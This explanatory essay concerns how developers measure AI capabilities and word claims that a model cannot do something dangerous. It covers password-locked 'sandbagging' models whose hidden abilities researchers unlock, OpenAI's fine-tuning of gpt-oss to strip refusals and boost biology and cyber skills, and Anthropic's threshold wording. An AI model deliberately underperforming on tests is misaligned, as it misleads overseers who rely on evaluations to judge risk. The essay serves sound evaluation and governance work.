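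The four main tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions. The locked models had about 7 billion weights, and most imitated a model with 1 billion. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on good worked answers, the ability usually came back quickly. On tasks with long answers, a single example often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. On the code explanations, the model improved but never reached its full hidden level, probably because the hidden skill came from a kind of reinforcement learning and was better than the reference answers.

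Training on one type of problem often unlocked others. A model whose mathematics and programming abilities were both locked recovered both after training on examples of only one, even when the two had different passwords. Examples from an area that had never been locked did not help much.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked model on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own hidden level, however many answers they added. They note that this weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude.

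Without any good examples to train on, the researchers used reinforcement learning. One method ran for 50 rounds, each time generating 640 answers and training on the best 64, so it used 32,000 graded answers where a single worked example might have been enough. It recovered most of the programming and code-explanation ability but did much worse on mathematics, because the imitated model was so bad at it that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing from a model locked to produce only random tokens.

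A lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models of 18 million weights that had the lock from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, but still only a small number.

These results suggest that the miss rate can be low when testers have good examples and the hidden ability resembles a planted one, but they do not give a reliable figure. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a later study that also used locked models, had only ten models and one team of testers, and its authors say they cannot offer statistical guarantees. Even a team that recovered ten planted abilities out of ten could have a true miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, failing to find a dangerous ability could cut the odds that the model has it by a factor of only about four.

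Planted abilities may also be easier to find than natural ones. An editor who tests a proofreader by planting 20 spelling mistakes in a manuscript learns something about how well the proofreader catches other spelling mistakes, but very little about how well they catch errors of fact. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals or reasoning. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models specifically to do the hidden tasks well, which may have made the ability easier to elicit.

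*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a stronger lock that changes the model's internal calculations as well as its answers when the password is missing. If testers succeed against many different locks, the way an ability is hidden probably matters less. But researchers can only plant an ability that someone can already observe, so nobody can build a test whose right answer is a skill that no known method brings out.

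The tests also leave out tools and new training. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they exclude prompts that supply the capability themselves. An instruction to translate like a professional would count, but a French dictionary would not. So a perfect score on planted abilities would show that testers can find latent capabilities, but not how much a debugger, a library or a better scaffold might add.

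### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one, which has about 120 billion weights, as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical experts, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing. They simulated this attacker with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods.

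They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its other abilities stayed about the same. They then gave one version a web browser and trained it on biology. Its exercises included laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors. They gave a second version a terminal and a browser and trained it on 264 security exercises.

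The biology version improved substantially on many tests, mostly because it had stopped refusing and could use the browser. It beat o3 on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, by a single point, and scored lower on the rest. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average. It remained worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols.

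Security training achieved much less. The score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model could complete an attack on the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger model and had it choose among several possible next actions. None of these methods added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching for flaws in a copy of some software might be able to make that many attempts, but repeated failures on a live system would risk detection.

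OpenAI's safety framework labels a capability "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach that level in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity.

This was a serious attempt to bound what human attackers could achieve with the model, since few could match OpenAI's training methods. Wallace and colleagues still list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were small and contained no previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. They mostly used simple scaffolds, although other researchers had got better results with ones that divide work among several agents. They did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, but they have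 some evidence that this omission matters little. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet it scored about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that cut.

The comparison with o3 also assumes that OpenAI was right to judge o3 below High. If it was, a model weaker than o3 should be below High too. But that judgement was another claim about what a model could not do. If the testers had missed something in o3, the comparison would be weaker evidence that gpt-oss is below High.

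A larger problem is that the study estimates what a strong attacker could have done in mid-2025, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can combine them with scaffolds, data and teacher models that appear later. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, examples from a stronger model widened the range of problems a small model could solve, so the lack of improvement from one teacher in 2025 does not show how much a far better one might add.

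### Estimating the remaining gap

Even if testers cannot prove they have reached a ceiling, they can try to estimate how far away it is. METR made an early attempt with its measurements of GPT-4 in March 2024. OpenAI's own further training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's extra work on elicitation then raised the success rate only from 30% to 38%.

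That last difference was not statistically significant. Each figure had a margin of error of about 6 points, so if the errors were independent, the data would fit a true gain of anything from zero to about 16 points. A developer who needs to allow for later gains should plan for the upper end.

METR said its estimate could be too high, because it had chosen tasks on which its agents were likely to do neither very well nor very badly, which can exaggerate differences. The estimate could also be too low, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, and because its tasks were not mainly about dangerous abilities, for which OpenAI might have left more room for improvement. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so a careless choice of scaffold can produce a low score. The models tested are now long out of date. METR's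 comparison of scaffolds in February 2026 likewise found little gain over a competent baseline, but it covered only two commercial products.

Another way to estimate the gap is to compare messy tasks with the tasks that developers train on most. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily on problems that software can check, such as programming, so a model's score on those problems may be close to the best anyone can get at a similar running cost. Messier tasks may have more room for improvement. A cautious tester could assume that, with better elicitation, the model would do as well on a messy task as it already does on a heavily trained task of similar difficulty.

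The gpt-oss results fit the first half of this argument. The model mostly failed the security exercises for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach. It already had extensive training in that sort of work, and Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that extra security training added little. The second half is weaker because nobody can reliably match the difficulty of a programming task to that of planning an experiment, and a model might have an unusual talent in an area that its developer barely trained. The method also becomes less reassuring as programming ability improves, since the assumed level on every other task rises with it.

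### Gains expressed as training compute

Compute-equivalent gain expresses later improvements in a common unit. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) restated this as a gain of about five times for less than 1% of the original training cost. That wording presents a fivefold gain as typical, although most techniques exceeded it, so a margin based on it would probably be too small.

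No single multiplier would suit every task. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved it at that task more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but brought no gain on many other language tests. Cleaning scientific training data and taking a majority vote over many answers were together equivalent to more than 2,000 times the training compute on two mathematics benchmarks, but on two broader science benchmarks Davidson and colleagues could establish only that the gain was more than sixfold. They also warn that a fivefold gain on one benchmark does not make a model as useful overall as five times the training compute would.

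The gain also depends on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats it as a function of training compute rather than a fixed number. Davidson and colleagues took each figure at the original experiment's scale, although they knew that some techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, help larger models more.

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published by Epoch AI in August 2025, gives a newer figure. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length. On three science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models gained the equivalent of roughly ten times as much compute. This shows how much a new method can improve a model that has already had extensive training, but not what outsiders could have achieved,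 because OpenAI produced the gain with its own training methods.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a similar conversion for computing at run time, in which each tenfold increase might count as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. An attacker who uses 100 times as much computing per attempt would then get the equivalent of 10¹·⁴, or about 25, times as much training. The paper warns against relying on this rule because the benefit depends on the task. On the clinical questions that McFadyen and colleagues tested, extending a single attempt beyond the usual amount of computing gained almost nothing, so the multiplier there would be close to one.

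Developers can still use these figures to choose what to test. A developer who expects later gains equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute could test a related model trained with ten times as much compute. If that model stayed well below the danger threshold, the smaller one would look safer. The comparison would not cover a tool that supplies something training cannot, such as live access to a target's network.

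### Inner and outer bounds

A test normally produces one number, the best result the testers achieved. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) proposes a mathematical method for finding an upper bound as well, so that the system's true limit lies between the two numbers. The method applies to a fixed system with a fixed budget and finite lists of situations and possible actions.

Let C be the set of all strategies that the system can carry out within the budget, including random mixtures of them. The tester cannot see C directly but can approximate it from both sides:

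I ⊆ C ⊆ P.

The inner set, I, contains the strategies that the tester has got the system to use, and mixtures of them. To build the outer set, P, the tester chooses many scoring rules, finds the best score the system can reach under each, and discards every strategy that would score higher. For any new task, the best strategy in I gives a lower bound on performance, and the best in P gives an upper bound.

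Finding that best score is difficult. Liu's proof assumes that, for each scoring rule, the tester has found a strategy within a known distance of the best one the system has. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can justify that assumption. Suppose a tester gets a 10% success rate, assumes it is within 5 points of the best possible and reports an upper bound of 15%. If someone later gets 70% from the same system with the same budget, the bound was already false when the tester reported it.

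Building the outer set can also take an enormous number of tests. For ten situations with two possible actions in each, Liu proves that about 3 × 10²² scoring rules are enough to bring the upper and lower bounds within about 14 percentage points of each other. Far fewer might be enough, but Liu also proves that, for very precise measurements, even the minimum number grows exponentially with the number of situations.

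Open-ended use is even harder to measure. For a system with two possible actions, Liu shows that the worst-case average error is half the share of use that the tester has not examined. If 100 situations make up 80% of what people will ask, and the tester measures each one perfectly, the error can be as large as 10 points. If no situation recurs exactly, the worst-case error remains 50 points after any finite number of tests, the same as with no tests.

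This result assumes that performance in one situation is no evidence about performance in another, which is too pessimistic for real models. A model that fails a hundred simple break-ins will probably fail a harder one. A tester who relies on that pattern can get a much tighter bound, but has to justify the assumption that failures carry over, including to scaffolds and tools that did not exist during testing.

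## How inability claims should be worded

A developer that cannot measure a model's ceiling still has to tell regulators, customers and its own board what the model cannot do. The evidence it needs depends on how it words the claim. "The model cannot do this" covers every tool and budget anyone will ever try, whereas "we could not get the model to do this" covers only what the testers tried. Some claims between these two are more useful because tests can support them and later events can refute them.

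### Four forms of claim

All the claims in this table concern a dangerous task X. In the third claim, δ is the score at which the developer would treat the system as dangerous, and D is an expiry date.

| Claim | What it requires | Evidence for it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do X | The bounded view, with a ceiling below the danger threshold | Proof of the ceiling, which no test supplies | One success, by anyone, at any time |
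| We could not get the model to do X | Neither view | Full records of the tests | A success in those records |
| A system of this model with stated tools, budget and actors scores below δ until date D, with stated confidence | Neither view, but gains before D must stay within the margin | Tests at the full budget, plus a forecast of gains until D | A score of δ or more under those conditions before D |
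| The model adds no more than a stated amount to what the tools allow without it | Neither view, but the difference must stay small | Trials with and without the model | A trial that finds a larger difference |

"The model cannot do X" is also ambiguous. It may mean only that the weights alone cannot do X, and a person using the model with a debugger might still be able to. If it means that no system built on the weights can do X, the developer is also making a claim about tools that do not exist yet.

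"We could not get the model to do X" describes the past, so someone else's later success does not contradict it. But a tester who spent five minutes can say it as truthfully as one who spent a year. The claim is useful only with an accurate description of the effort, and developers can get that description wrong. Six days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, it corrected one passage from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". In any test of ability, a failure with unlimited tokens is much stronger evidence of inability than a failure after running out.

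People on both sides of the dispute can accept the third form. It is compatible with the unbounded view because it allows that a larger budget or a better tool might take the score past δ. Someone who holds the bounded view would expect the developer to be able to renew such a claim many times.

The fourth form relies on the comparison that shows what the model itself contributes, and its weak point is the choice of baseline. If ten successive models each add 3 points to what people could do with the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its model added little, although together they added 30 points. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on what a team could do otherwise, for example "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". Goemans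 and colleagues also warn that the trials are expensive and that volunteers may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers.

### What the early templates specified

The third form combines elements of two safety-case templates from 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out the inability argument. A red team (testers acting as attackers) lists ways to cause a catastrophe and designs proxy tasks for them. The developer fine-tunes the model on those tasks and shows that it still fails. The developer then has to argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out ability, that the model will keep failing throughout a "deployment window", and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm.

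The deployment window is a time limit. The developer would need a new assessment to extend it, much as companies in other industries renew their safety certificates. Yet Clymer and colleagues word the overall claim without limits, saying the model is "incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting". They allow the model "substantial computation resources" but do not say how much computation that is.

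They rate dangerous-capability tests as practical and potentially strong evidence, provided the developer shows a large safety margin. But they expect inability arguments to stop working as models improve. A model that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities too.

Goemans and colleagues specify actors and their budgets. Their "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, has up to $1,000 and several weeks for an operation, while a well-resourced state has between $10 million and $1 billion, and years. To support an inability claim about the non-expert, testers may need only modest elicitation, but for a claim about the state they would need the best available prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning.

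Goemans and colleagues ask for monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline, rather than an expiry date. They admit that harm could come faster than anyone can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Their template treats each supported claim as simply true, though they suggest attaching probabilities in future work.

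### An invented claim, rewritten

Suppose a developer writes, "Model M cannot break into the computers that control a power grid." The model, the claim, and the test results and forecasts below are invented. The $1,000 limit comes from the non-expert described by Goemans and colleagues, and the token price roughly matches the price in AISI's security tests.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and access | M, version 1, on the developer's servers only, with no fine-tuning by customers |
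| Actor | One technical non-expert with up to four weeks |
| Tools | A terminal, a debugger, a web browser, and any scaffold published before the expiry date |
| Budget | 100 attempts per exercise at 50 million tokens each, which is 5 billion tokens or about $1,000 at January prices |
| Task | Private exercises on copies of grid-control software, each solved if any attempt succeeds |
| Danger threshold, δ | 30%, the average for people with one to three years' security experience and no AI |
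| Measured score | 12 exercises out of 100 |
| Period | 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
| Confidence | At least 80% |

In the third form, the claim becomes: "Until 30 June 2027, a technical non-expert who uses M through our servers, with these tools and this budget, will solve fewer than 30% of exercises of this kind. We are at least 80% confident of this."

If M solved 12 of 100 exercises, its success rate on all exercises of this kind could be as high as about 19%, at 95% confidence. The developer forecasts, with 90% confidence, that better prompts and scaffolds will add at most 8 percentage points by 30 June. The total is 27%, which is below the threshold.

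The developer also estimates a 5% chance that the testers got less out of M than a non-expert would have. The claim holds if the sampling estimate, the forecast and the elicitation are all sound. If the 95% confidence level is treated as an ordinary probability, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 5% + 10% + 5% = 20%.

An inability claim with an 80% chance of being true is not enough by itself for a decision about catastrophic risk. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during the deployment window. If the claim has a 20% chance of being false, the developer would also have to show that the chance of catastrophe, if it is false, is at most 1 in 200. That would probably take other protections, such as monitoring for attacks.

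The exercises are also only a proxy, so the developer needs separate evidence that someone who scores below 30% on them would fail against a real grid.

### Events that would void it

If a non-expert scores 35% in May under the stated conditions, the claim was false. A government reaching that score with a hundred times the budget would not refute it, because the claim does not cover governments. The developer should list in advance the events that would change the conditions so much that it could no longer rely on the claim and would have to test again.

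One is a tenfold larger budget. Suppose each tenfold increase in tokens adds 6 points, so that M solves 18 exercises instead of 12. The true rate could then be as high as about 26%, and adding the 8 points for later gains gives 34%, which is over the threshold. Attackers might not have to spend more to reach that budget, because if the price of running M fell by 90%, the same $1,000 would buy 50 billion tokens per exercise. The budget therefore needs to be stated in tokens as well as dollars.

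Token budgets can greatly affect measured capability. AISI estimated time horizons on security tasks at an 80% success rate (METR uses 50%). One recent model's horizon was around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and around 4 hours with 50 million. A developer that tested only the smaller budget might have claimed that the model could not reliably do two-hour tasks.

A new tool would also void the claim. Suppose that in March another company releases a program that turns a crash in grid-control software into a working exploit. Because the program is not on the list of tools, the developer has to repeat the exercises with it. If M now solves 45 out of 100, the developer cannot renew the claim in its old form. A claim in the fourth form might still survive. If non-experts with the new program solve 40 exercises without M, then M adds only 5 points, and withdrawing it would do little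 to protect the grid.

The third event is the release or theft of the weights. The claim assumed that customers could not fine-tune M, but anyone with a copy of the weights could. Governments and criminal groups could also run M with far larger budgets.

### Why a claim can carry less once the weights are public

The claim about M only has to support offering it for six more months. A claim used to support publishing the weights would need a margin large enough to cover every later capability gain, because that decision has no end date.

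If the estimate starts at 19% and keeps rising by the forecast 8 points per half-year, it passes 30% after a little over eight months. It could still pass 30% if progress slows. If the gain halves every six months, to 4 points, then 2, then 1, the total approaches 16 points and the estimate levels off at 35%, as the bounded view predicts, but it still passes 30% within a year. Under that slower forecast, the developer would need a measured score of about 7 exercises out of 100, instead of 12, to publish M safely. Even that limit is too lenient, because it leaves out whatever people could add by fine-tuning M.

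Goemans and colleagues make the same point without numbers, saying that the safety case for an open model may need more foresight and a more future-proof view of the risks.

Publishing a model's weights also creates a problem for Clymer and colleagues' wording. They say an inability argument should hold even if the model is open-source, but they ask the developer to show only that the model stays incapable during the deployment window, which has no end for a published model. A developer can still truthfully make the six-month claim about M, but that claim would not justify publishing the weights.

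### The wording in use in 2026

Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, contains several of the fields above. It sets one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 in the company's system cards) and another for novel ones (CB-2). A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons. The actor for CB-2 is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities.

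The policy also sets a cost limit for one claim. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". The thresholds don't include test scores, and Anthropic explains that it cannot yet give very specific details in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed one. The policy sets no expiry date for individual claims, but Anthropic promises a new report on its models' risks every three to six months, which gives it a regular occasion to revise them.

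Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) applies the two weapons thresholds, stating that "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities", but not CB-2. Treating the model as CB-1 is cautious, because the extra safeguards apply even if it is in fact weaker. Treating it as below CB-2 is safe only if it really is below CB-2, so that decision depends on a claim of inability.

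The summary supports that claim by comparing Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from it and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. As with OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, the claim is only as reliable as the judgement about the earlier model. Anthropic had worded that judgement more directly, saying that Mythos 5.1 "falls short of the CB-2 threshold". MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that judgement and noted that the judgement depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such tests are slow to repeat when a new scaffold or tool appears.

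On computer security, the Opus 5.5 card uses the second form: "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." The card for Claude Sonnet 5 comes closer to the fourth form. In it, Anthropic considers the model to be of "limited" help to people who otherwise could not develop chemical or biological weapons, and adds that it is uncertain. A critic would need to know how much help counts as limited to refute that.

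Saying only that a model did not reach a threshold can also leave out how clear that judgement was and what the model can still do. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. The company thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The label's meaning has also changed. According to ConductAtlas's *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but since version 3.3, from May 2026, it has concerned replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but "not CB-2" may not mean quite the same thing before and after the change, so claims that use the label should include the version number.

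Margins have become vaguer in at least one respect. Anthropic's 10% pass mark from 2023 gave outsiders a number to check. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment under the ordinary safeguards if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, grades many claims in words. It calls the company's models "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and describes some dangers as "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". One reader might take "somewhat unlikely" to mean 10% and another 40%.

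Sometimes a developer cannot support any inability claim and says so. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. OpenAI made a similar "cannot rule out" statement about Astra. "Cannot rule out" is the right wording when the measured score plus the margin exceeds δ. It means that the developer's evidence is too weak to exclude the ability, not that the model has it.

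The wording of an inability claim can determine which safeguards apply to users. *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* (The Indian Express) describes a report in which Anthropic said it had stopped several attempts to use its models for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. Older models such as Claude Opus 4 had lighter rules for biology because tests had shown that they could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research. As reported, that claim specifies a skilled user but no tools, budget or expiry date, so it doesn't indicate when Anthropic should test those models again.

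### Whether anyone could use such a claim

An official who has to approve or block a release needs a yes or a no, and may find a claim with nine fields useless. Most readers will remember "below the danger threshold" and forget the rest. After an accident, the developer can point to whichever condition the attacker did not meet. The numbers may also look more reliable than they are. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical risk threshold because it would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach".

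Decisions about release already come with conditions, such as who gets access and with which safeguards. Engineers in older industries also attach conditions to their safety claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a standard definition under which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Engineers keep the case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. Individual rules can be just as specific and still be usable. Clymer and colleagues mention one from aviation, under which a navigation system must place the aircraft within a circle with a radius of 10 nautical miles at a stated reliability.

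Instead of working through all nine fields, the official can follow a short instruction for model M: keep M available until 30 June, test it again if the price of running it falls tenfold or a new kind of attack tool appears, and restrict access if a new test finds more than 14 of the 100 exercises solved. The upper estimate plus the 8-point margin is just below 30% at 14 solved exercises and just above it at 15. The official could not get such an instruction from "The model cannot do X", because that claim leaves out what would change the answer.

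A developer could choose conditions so narrow that its inability claim is almost certain to hold, such as no tools and a single attempt. The low scores on the original CyberSecEval 2 prompt were accurate under conditions much like these. An independent party therefore has to check that the conditions match what real attackers can do. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that auditors withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the developer's case.

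A percentage need not be false precision, because a developer that says it is 80% confident a model cannot do a task is making the same uncertain judgement as one that says the model is "unlikely" to do it. The percentage also lets readers check how often the developer is right. If a developer makes fifty claims at 80% confidence, about ten should turn out false. If twenty-five do, readers have reason to trust its next claim less. This check works only if people find out when a claim fails, and attackers who build a better scaffold have good reason to keep it secret. A developer can allow for this by testing with more tokens and better tools than it expects attackers to have.
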